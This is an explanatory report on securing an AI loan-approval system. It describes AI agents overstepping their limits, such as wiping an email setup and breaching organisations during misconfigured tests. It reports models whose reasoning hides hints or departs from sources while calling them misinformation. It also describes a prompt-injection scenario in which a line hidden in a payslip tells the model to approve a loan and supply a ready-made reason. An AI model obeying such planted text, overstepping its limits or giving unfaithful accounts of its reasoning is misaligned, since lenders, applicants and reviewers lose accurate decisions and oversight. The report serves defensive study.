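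The review organises problems that engineers have described, so it can't show how often drift has let an attacker in. The mechanism is plausible, though, particularly for hosted models, because the provider can change a model's behaviour at will, as Rescorla points out. The lender's test results could therefore go out of date even if nobody at the lender changed anything.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars use an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight. The lender could write one that names the types of applicant, the maximum loan, the tools the system may use and the share of files an officer must open. This would at least make drift visible, because someone would have to change the document before raising the loan limit.

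### Tools that nobody approved

Staff may also bring in their own AI systems. A loan officer with a long queue might paste a bank statement into a free chatbot to get a summary. The lender's document scanner and permissions don't cover the chatbot, and its log doesn't record the exchange. If the statement includes a hidden instruction, the officer may read a manipulated summary and then enter a decision under their own name.

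This kind of use appears to be common. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about their use of AI, as Desmarais (2025) reports in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*. The workplace results cover more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who used AI, 48% had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into public AI tools, even if only rarely, and 34% did so at least sometimes. Some 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer permitted it.

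Such behaviour was more common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than where they had no policy (33%). Only about 6% of employees reported a ban. KPMG takes the difference as a sign that bans may not work. Alternatively, employers may ban these tools after finding that staff already use them, or bans may be more common in workplaces with more sensitive data to paste. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

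The figures are self-reported and nearly two years old, so the current share could be quite different, but they still suggest a lender can't rely on a ban alone. In the same survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. An officer who has a good approved tool has less reason to look for another.

### Who gains and who answers for the loss?

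A lender that approves loans in minutes can attract customers and employ fewer loan officers. It sees those benefits every month, whereas an attack may never happen or may go unnoticed. Part of the harm falls on applicants and victims of identity theft, and a lender that sells its loans to investors can pass on some of the losses from bad approvals. Anderson's rule about incentives therefore applies to permissions as well as to fraud, because the people who decide how much freedom to give the system often don't bear the harm when it goes wrong.

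Individual employees face a smaller version of the same problem. Almost half of those in the KPMG survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Employees under more strain also tended to use AI more complacently, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies build and run the system. The model provider can reasonably say it doesn't know what permissions its customers grant. The integrator, the company that connects the model to the lender's files, can say it built what the lender ordered. The lender may think it bought a product that others had already made secure. Rescorla's example is software that transcribes medical appointments, which can involve a patient, a clinic, a transcription company, a model provider and a health-records company. The patient's data are at risk, but the clinic chose the transcription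 company.

A deployer may see little of why an agent fails. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped mid-answer on politically sensitive topics and reported only an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the provider. They also ask whether the person who made the request, the agent, the owner, the developers of OpenClaw or the model provider was at fault for the wiped email setup, but leave the question open.

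Few organisations seem to be filling the gap. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of that group had security practices for managing AI risks, though the share may be higher among users, since some of the group had not started using AI. Among all businesses, 15% reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones. A board member was responsible for cyber security at 31% of businesses. These figures don't show who is responsible for AI security in particular, but a lender that never reviews its suppliers is unlikely to discover that each of them has left the same task to someone else.

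### Would strict permissions be enough?

For agents that act in the world, ordinary technical hardening is largely the right response to these risks. The worst failures in *Agents of Chaos* needed permissions that the owners could have withheld. An agent that can't run arbitrary commands can't wipe its email setup, and impersonating its owner is much harder if it checks a permanent account number in every conversation. Shapira and colleagues accept that better engineering can probably fix some of the failures, and Rescorla describes limiting the damage as current best practice. A lender should therefore restrict permissions before trying more elaborate defenses.

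Isolation works only if people configure it correctly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A misconfigured test environment caused the breaches, and no outside attacker was needed.

Permissions also tend to grow, because an agent becomes more useful with each one. An officer who has to approve every email will soon ask the lender to let the system send routine ones by itself. Someone at the lender then has to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk. A permission system can only enforce that decision, and it can't restrict a chatbot that the officer opens on a personal phone.

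The largest remaining risk is that an attack manipulates the system's verdict. Rescorla notes that defences which restrict an agent's actions can prevent harmful side effects but can't stop an attack that only asks for a positive review. Lender B's system has no dangerous permission to remove, because it only reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. A hidden instruction can corrupt that recommendation without making the system do anything else. Whether the ring gets its loan then depends on the officer.

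## Can explanations and human reviewers catch a manipulated decision?

Explanations and human reviewers catch some manipulated decisions, but both are least reliable when a wrong recommendation comes with a plausible reason. An attacker who can change the recommendation can often change the explanation too. In three of the 18 papers that Lin found, the hidden text dictated the whole review. A loan applicant could likewise add a line to a payslip instructing the lender's model to approve the loan and cite "steady salary, low existing debt", so that the explanation the officer reads is one the applicant wrote.

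### How a biased model can look fair

The best-known explanation tools were built for systems that score people on tables of figures. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of an applicant's data, run them through the model and measure how the result changes. They then report how much each feature, such as income or age, contributed to the decision.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this procedure. The altered copies often don't resemble real people's data, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models that apply a biased rule *f* to real people and a harmless rule *ψ* to everything else:

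*e(x) = f(x)* if *x* looks like real data, and *e(x) = ψ(x)* otherwise

The explanation tool therefore mostly examines the harmless rule, while applicants get the biased one.

One of the three test datasets described 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only gender, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. For held-out applicants, the attack shifted the main explanation from gender to the loan rate in 91% of cases with LIME and 85% with SHAP. A person refused because of their gender could therefore have received an explanation about the size of their repayments. On two crime datasets, where the biased rule used only race, the attack shifted the main explanation away from race in every case with LIME. With SHAP, it did so in 84% of cases on one dataset and 100% on the other.

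The credit model disguised to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule on only 80% of the test applicants, so it applied less of the bias it was meant to hide. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which gives an auditor a reason to try more than one tool. Researchers have since proposed defences in response to *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, including *SHLIME* (2025).

Only someone who controls the model can carry out this attack. A fraud ring with access only to the upload page can't, but a supplier could use it to sell the lender a discriminatory scoring model that passes an audit.

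### Explanations between opponents

An explanation can mislead without any such trick. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. Its main adversarial example is a bank that has refused someone a loan.

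Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision has no single correct explanation, so the bank can choose one that suits it. For example, the bank might explain a refusal by naming a change that would have led to approval, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. They found more than 100 such explanations for each person in the German credit data. The available explanations also depend on the model. In an experiment with a typical applicant, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

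A bank could therefore pick the explanation least likely to provoke a complaint without saying anything false. Bordt and colleagues think examiners would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. If society won't give the bank this much discretion, the only solution they see is to require interpretable models instead of opaque ones for such decisions.

They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act. The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't specify which explanation the bank should give when many are accurate.

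A hidden instruction lets a loan applicant influence the explanation on the loan officer's screen without anyone at the lender noticing. The setting still seems cooperative because the officer and the lender both want good loans, but the applicant has every reason to mislead the officer.

### Does a language model's reasoning reveal what influenced it?

A language model can write its own explanation, and many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The lender might hope that the chain of thought would mention a hidden instruction that had affected the recommendation. Researchers have tested something similar by giving models a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

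*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as an answer favoured by the user or a clue in metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to the user's view, the rate across models was 53.9%.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of them. Keyword searches are crude, however, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The differences between models are large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

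*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a different test, which removes one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. Across 16 models, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time for most general-purpose ones. For o4-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. The test probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because removing an important sentence may not change the answer if another sentence repeats its content.

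A model's reasoning can also make departing from the evidence look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how three models reasoned when their task was to follow a given source. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning texts were faithful. Someone who saw Claude's reasoning but not the original instruction could easily mistake the departure for sensible caution. At the lender, similar reasoning could justify ignoring a genuine payslip.

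*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably argues that tests that count mentions of a hint can mislead, because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Its experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Young also cites an argument that reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it's an imperfect record, as long as it tends to show signs of bad behaviour. The lender should therefore store the full reasoning and treat any mention of instructions in a payslip as a serious warning, but it can't take the absence of a mention as evidence that the file is genuine.

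### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied attacks on the explanation itself. They describe a decision made with AI as a chain:

*x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → yₕ*

The model receives an input *x*, such as a loan application, and produces a prediction *ŷ* and an explanation *e*. A person *H* considers both and makes the final decision *yₕ*. Most research on attacks deals with the first half of this process. Fan and colleagues instead assume that the prediction is already wrong and the attacker can influence only the explanation, for instance through prompt injection or by altering the text before it reaches the screen.

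They measure the effect with a "trust miscalibration gap":

*ΔT(q, s) = Eᵤ[T(u, q, a)] − Eᵤ[T(u, q, b)]*

Here *T* is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user *u* reports on question *q*, and *Eᵤ* is the average over users. The explanation *a* is adversarial and uses persuasive strategy *s*, while *b* is benign. If people could always recognise a wrong answer, the gap would be strongly negative. A gap near zero means they trust wrong answers about as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

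The study had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions, along with an AI system's answer and explanation for each question. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, which were two to five sentences long and combined reasoning, evidence, tone and layout in different ways. Participants rated their trust and said whether it came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge or their general view of AI.

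The table shows average trust for selected groups of ratings. The correct-answer figures for all ratings and for hard questions are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
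| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust in right and wrong answers was nearly identical, but this holds only for the ratings that participants based on the explanation, about 65% of them. Over all ratings, people trusted wrong answers somewhat less. The comparison within the 65% may also make the attack look more effective than it was, because a participant who spotted an error might say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude that rating.

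Even so, a difference of 0.37 on a seven-point scale is small, given that the AI is plainly wrong in one case and right in the other. The results for hard questions and for business are more worrying for the lender. Officers ask for a recommendation partly because some files are hard to judge, and a good explanation may do the most harm on those files.

The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert and tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals generally worked less well. One combination that included citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis had a gap of +0.91. But the design allowed 126 combinations, or about 45 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some of the top combinations probably ranked highly by chance.

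Younger people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24, compared with −0.60 for those aged 45 to 54. It was −0.19 for people without a bachelor's degree and −0.56 for those with one. The younger and less educated groups may overlap, since 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and some were probably still studying. Participants aged 65 or over had the largest gap, −1.07, but there were only five of them.

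Fan and colleagues also class people who strongly trusted AI beforehand as especially vulnerable. This group's average trust rating for wrong answers was 4.61, higher than other groups'. But its rating for correct answers was 5.78, a gap of −1.17, so by the study's own measure it was good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Whether these people are better described as vulnerable or discerning depends on how much trust someone needs before acting on an answer.

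The study can't answer that question because it measured reported trust, not decisions. Participants never had to approve anything or face consequences for a mistake, and a loan officer who rates an explanation 4.4 might still sign, or might phone the employer. Participants also mostly judged subjects outside their work, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that trained professionals may react differently. They suggest that their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings with time pressure, but the experiment doesn't show this, and an experienced officer might be harder to fool.

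Another limit is that right answers always came with benign explanations and wrong answers with adversarial ones, so the gap combines the effects of the persuasive wording and of the answer being wrong. Comparing persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer would show how much the wording adds.

### Persuasion that changes behaviour

Better evidence that AI-written text changes what people do comes from another setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could earn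 bonuses for success.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the debaters. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that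 a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These numbers don't transfer directly to the lender, because the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and dealt mostly with political opinions, whereas an officer reads a few sentences about one applicant. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again a median of ten months later. This fading does little to protect the lender, because an officer can approve a loan within minutes of reading the explanation.

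The result about length is more useful because the lender decides how much the system may write, and can limit it to a few claims that an officer has time to check. Adding a chat assistant that could defend its recommendation at length would make the setting much closer to the one in which Hackenburg and colleagues found the largest effects.

### What a reviewer needs

A lender that can't rely on explanations may still hope that its officers will notice when something is wrong. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for this, which Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, summarise:

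1. Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the system, and about what will happen if they intervene.
2. Causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome.
3. Self-control: the reviewer is in command of their own actions, which fatigue, intoxication or threats can prevent.
4. Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to do the job properly.

The lender can partly meet the second condition with a button that overrides the recommendation. But officers will use the button less if every override needs a manager's signature and a written justification, while an approval takes one click. Performance targets can also undermine self-control and good intentions. If ten officers (an invented number) share the 500 files that arrive each working day, each has less than ten minutes per file in an eight-hour day.

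The doctored payslip mainly undermines the first condition. An officer may be alert, honest and free to refuse, but can't object to an instruction they have never seen. Knowing how language models work helps only a little, because the file looks the same on screen as a genuine one. The officer needs access to evidence that the attacker doesn't control.

Ditz and colleagues, a group led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that organisations must also secure human oversight, because attackers can target it.

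### How often do people follow a wrong machine?

In experiments on automation bias, even trained professionals often accept wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all groups were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 45%.

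Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half saw correct advice from a language model on six written cases. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. The doctors with correct advice scored about 85% on average, and the others scored about 73%. This difference reflects both the harm done by the errors and the loss of correct advice on those three cases.

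Both studies are small, and neither involves lending. Doctors may also defer more on a test than with a patient. But a real attacker could practise on the same model and choose the most convincing explanation. Nobody did this to produce the errors in these studies, so a real attack might fool reviewers more often.

Manipulated decisions are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading loan files is a different task, but an officer who finds nothing wrong in file after file has a similar reason to stop looking carefully.

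### One hundred manipulated files

Suppose that 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications are manipulated and the system recommends approving all 100. (All numbers here are invented.) If the officers reverse 30% of these recommendations, they catch 30 manipulated applications and let 70 through. If a persuasive explanation halves the rate to 15%, they catch 15 and let 85 through.

Adding a second officer would help slightly less than removing the persuasive explanation. With the explanation on the screen, each officer lets through 85% of the manipulated files. If their mistakes were independent, about 72 of the 100 files would pass both officers (0.85 × 0.85). That is slightly more than one officer lets through without the explanation, even though the lender would have doubled its reviewing staff. If both officers read the same explanation and make the same mistakes, all 85 files will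 pass.

| Review | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, ordinary explanation | 30 | 70 |
| One officer, persuasive explanation | 15 | 85 |
| Two officers, persuasive explanation, independent mistakes | 28 | 72 |
| Two officers, persuasive explanation, identical mistakes | 15 | 85 |

Telling officers to be more suspicious can also lead them to reverse correct recommendations. If they wrongly reverse 2% of the recommendations on the other 9,900 files, 198 applicants will get the wrong result. Even if the officers catch 30 manipulated files, which is the best case, only 30 of their 228 reversals would be right. An officer whose reversals usually turn out to be mistakes will probably stop making them.

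The lender doesn't know the true rate of 30% or 15%, because it doesn't know which files are manipulated. It can easily count the share of recommendations that officers reverse, but it learns very little from that. A reversal rate of 2% could mean that the system is good, that the officers are careless or that an attacker is successful.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge must be able to:

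- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Another article requires deployers to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, especially knowledge and the power to intervene, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. But people can know about a bias and still fall for it, as the trained doctors did. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The word "effectively" may require a provider to show that oversight works, but a lender could plausibly try to comply with a training course, an override button and a warning on the screen. For remote biometric identification, the article generally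 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for credit.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame front-line staff for the results. He instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

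The critique applies strongly to the lender, which could approve the 85 manipulated files and then discipline the officer who signed them. The lender still has reason to keep its officers, because catching 15 files is better than catching none and an applicant needs someone with the authority to correct a wrongful refusal. Green's most useful demand is that organisations test whether oversight works before relying on it. Most policies assume it works until someone shows otherwise. Green wrote about governments, and before language models became common in offices, but neither difference weakens that demand.

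### Designs that improve checking

The best-supported change is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but they still followed it sometimes. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A lender that chooses software by asking its loan officers what they like could therefore pick a design that leaves them more likely to follow wrong advice.

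Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer with them took much less effort than solving the maze alone. The reward for a correct answer also affected overreliance. At the lender, "steady salary" is hard to check, but "salary 3,200, page 1, line 4" takes seconds to check if the screen shows that line of the original payslip beside the claim. This would expose an invented summary, but it would not expose a forged payslip.

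Fan and colleagues propose something similar, in which software would verify every number and citation in an explanation and mark those it couldn't confirm. They haven't tested it. They found that citations and statistics were the most reliable way to gain trust, and this check would make it harder for an attacker to gain that trust with made-up ones.

The officer needs a source outside the file, such as a call to the employer, to catch forged documents. No experiment cited here tests this for loans, but the results are consistent with it. In Fan and colleagues' study, ratings based on people's own knowledge separated right answers from wrong ones far better than ratings based on the explanation. These people chose what to rely on, so the comparison doesn't prove that giving everyone independent information would have the same effect.

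A second officer is more useful if they see the documents before the recommendation and don't know what the first officer decided. The lender can also slip files with known faults into the queue, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. This makes faults less rare and lets the lender estimate what share of them officers catch, which it otherwise can't measure.

If deciding first and checking two facts added two minutes to every file, the lender would need another 333 hours a month, or about two full-time officers. It might reserve the slower procedure for large loans and a random sample of the rest. It shouldn't use the AI system to choose which files get the slower procedure, because an instruction hidden in a file could make the model mark that file as routine.

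## Why are these attacks hard to detect, investigate and report?

These attacks are hard to detect because a manipulated decision looks like an ordinary mistake. They are hard to investigate because evidence soon disappears, and a supplier may hold much of what remains. They are hard to report because many reporting schemes are meant for break-ins or for AI systems that go wrong without outside interference, and a manipulated recommendation may be neither.

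### An attack that looks like a mistake

Suppose the lender learns in September that a June borrower earned much less than the system reported. The security team finds no intrusion or malware. The applicant used a valid account, the recommendation came with a plausible explanation, and an officer approved it. The model may have misread a blurred payslip, the applicant may have forged the payslip, or a hidden instruction may have changed the result. The lender's log would look much the same in all three cases.

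When an AI system fails, past incidents make a mistake seem the most likely explanation. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media, 95% of which involved no attacker. But the analysis could only count attacks that somebody had recognised, and its cases predate the widespread use of language models to read strangers' documents. OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top threat to language model applications in August 2026, despite few recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. The low number could mean that successful attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them.

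### Why most alarms are false

Suppose again that 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly files are manipulated, and that the lender buys a detector which flags 80% of those and 5% of honest files. (These numbers are invented.) The detector raises 80 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its 575 alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the share of files that are manipulated, *s* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of honest files it flags. Here *p* is so small that a modest *f* swamps the real alarms.

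The officers would have about 29 alarms to check every working day. At 15 minutes each, this would take 144 hours a month, which is almost a full-time job. Six out of seven checks would find nothing wrong, and these false alarms would delay loans for 495 honest applicants a month. Officers who get used to false alarms would probably start clearing alarms faster.

The table compares some ways to change the result.

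| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Detector flags every manipulated file | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Detector flags only 1% of honest files | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| A second, independent check with the original rates must also flag the file | 64 | about 25 | 72% |
| Original detector, but only 10 files are manipulated | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

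Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every manipulated file. Some attacks can be detected with few false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that their hidden-text detector wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of ordinary résumés.

A second check also helps, but 36 manipulated files now get through instead of 20. It has to be independent of the first, such as a call to the employer after a scan for hidden text. The last row may be the most realistic for hidden instructions, because they were rare in the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied.

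The lender could also group related alarms. Fifty files from one fraud ring may share a phrase or an employer's phone number, and an officer who sees them together is much more likely to recognise an attack.

### Investigating one suspicious loan

Once an officer suspects a file, investigators need to know exactly what the model received. The lender's log doesn't record the text that the software extracted from the payslip, the model version, the instructions in use that day or the model's reasoning. Investigators also need the original file, because a printout wouldn't show any white text.

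A fuller log can expose more sensitive information. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents saw a tension between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk's account of the workshop summary, NIST Internal Report 8621. At the lender, a complete log would contain a second copy of every applicant's bank statements, so the lender would have to restrict who can open the log and decide when to delete it.

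The investigators might then run the file through the model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce a different answer. ExecutiveGov lists this among the forensic problems in the NIST report. If a hidden instruction works one time in five, ten reruns have an 11% chance of all looking normal (0.8¹⁰).

A better test would run the model 100 times on the original file and 100 times on a copy without the suspicious text. If the model recommends approval much more often with the text, the text clearly affects the model. This would still not prove that the text caused the June decision, and the comparison is much less useful if the supplier has changed the model since then.

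Much of the remaining evidence may belong to other companies. According to ExecutiveGov, model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means to fix a problem. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. The lender needs to negotiate these terms before it signs, because a supplier has little reason to grant them during a dispute.

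The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends that companies also use the logs of the systems an agent acts on. A vendor may hold the agent's own record, but the company's email and file systems separately record what the agent did there. The agent doesn't write those logs, so they are a useful check on its own record.

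However, the piece gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If the lender becomes suspicious only after a borrower has missed three monthly payments, the relevant entries may already be gone.

### Stopping the damage

A lender whose system only makes recommendations can stop using them while it investigates. An agent that can send email and search files is harder to contain, because its access doesn't depend on a single machine. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating one host may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several tools and services.

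Such an agent typically holds a digital pass, called a token, that lets it into each service without a password. Switching off the agent's computer doesn't cancel the tokens, so anyone who has copied them can keep using them. The lender has to revoke each one, then look for anything the agent left behind, such as a newly authorised app or a note to other agents. It can do this quickly only if it already has a list of its agents and what each can access.

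The investigators also need to work out which other decisions the attack affected. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, warns that existing incident frameworks don't adequately cover decisions whose rationale nobody can observe. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down much more than it needs to. If the lender has kept the extracted text, it can search all 10,000 files for the same instruction and perhaps suspend only a few. Without that text, it may have to choose between halting all lending and continuing to use a system it doesn't trust.

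### When is manipulation an incident?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order required US agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so it doesn't imply that the systems are more capable than people.

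The voluntary SI incident practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. Their central concept is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

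The National Law Review notes that this definition treats actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. If a payslip contains an instruction to recommend approval and the lender's system follows it, that alone is not a control incident. The TechRadar piece calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction makes sense for developers who want to know when agents exceed their instructions without outside interference. But responders often have to act before they know whether an attacker was involved, so they may not know which definition applies.

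The agencies' definition leaves manipulation to ordinary cybersecurity reporting, which deals with attacks on a system or its information. The US legal definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise the integrity of information without lawful authority, and violations of security or acceptable-use policies. It probably covers a hidden instruction, but probably not choosing true phrases because the model responds favourably to them, unless the lender's rules forbid it.

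Not every incident has to be reported. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer-security incident, such as one that materially disrupts their services, but a few bad loans would rarely reach that threshold. A bank is more likely to file a suspicious activity report, the standard US report of suspected financial crime. The government would then learn of a possible fraud, but these reports are confidential, so the model's supplier and other lenders might never hear about the technique.

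NIST may eventually close some of this gap. It plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Gartner analyst Craig Porter says companies also lack a shared internal definition of an AI incident. Until they have one, the lender would be wise to send every suspected manipulation to both its security and fraud teams.

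It can also borrow from the October practices, whatever the incident is called. The agencies' recommendations include recording actions that a control rejected, and having both people and models from a different model family check important findings. Before restarting an agent, an operator should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. For the lender, this would mean running the original payslip and several reworded versions through the repaired system.

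### Flaws that don't fit the catalogue

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. Each record names the affected product and usually its versions, so users can check whether they need a fix. This can work for AI when a particular product has a particular fault. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, also known as EchoLeak, for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a specially written email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

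The doctored payslip fits such a record poorly because no list of versions separates safe language models from unsafe ones. Also, a lender that confirms every salary may have nothing to fix, even if it uses the same model.

Severity scores have a related problem. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst would have to decide whether the payslip's effect on integrity is low or high, and whether the officer's approval counts as user interaction. If the attack is otherwise easy to carry out remotely and needs no special access, the score depends on those two judgements:

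| Effect on integrity | Officer's approval counts as interaction | It doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |
| High | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |

Two careful analysts could therefore give the same attack quite different scores. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own setting, but it has no field for how often officers catch a bad recommendation.

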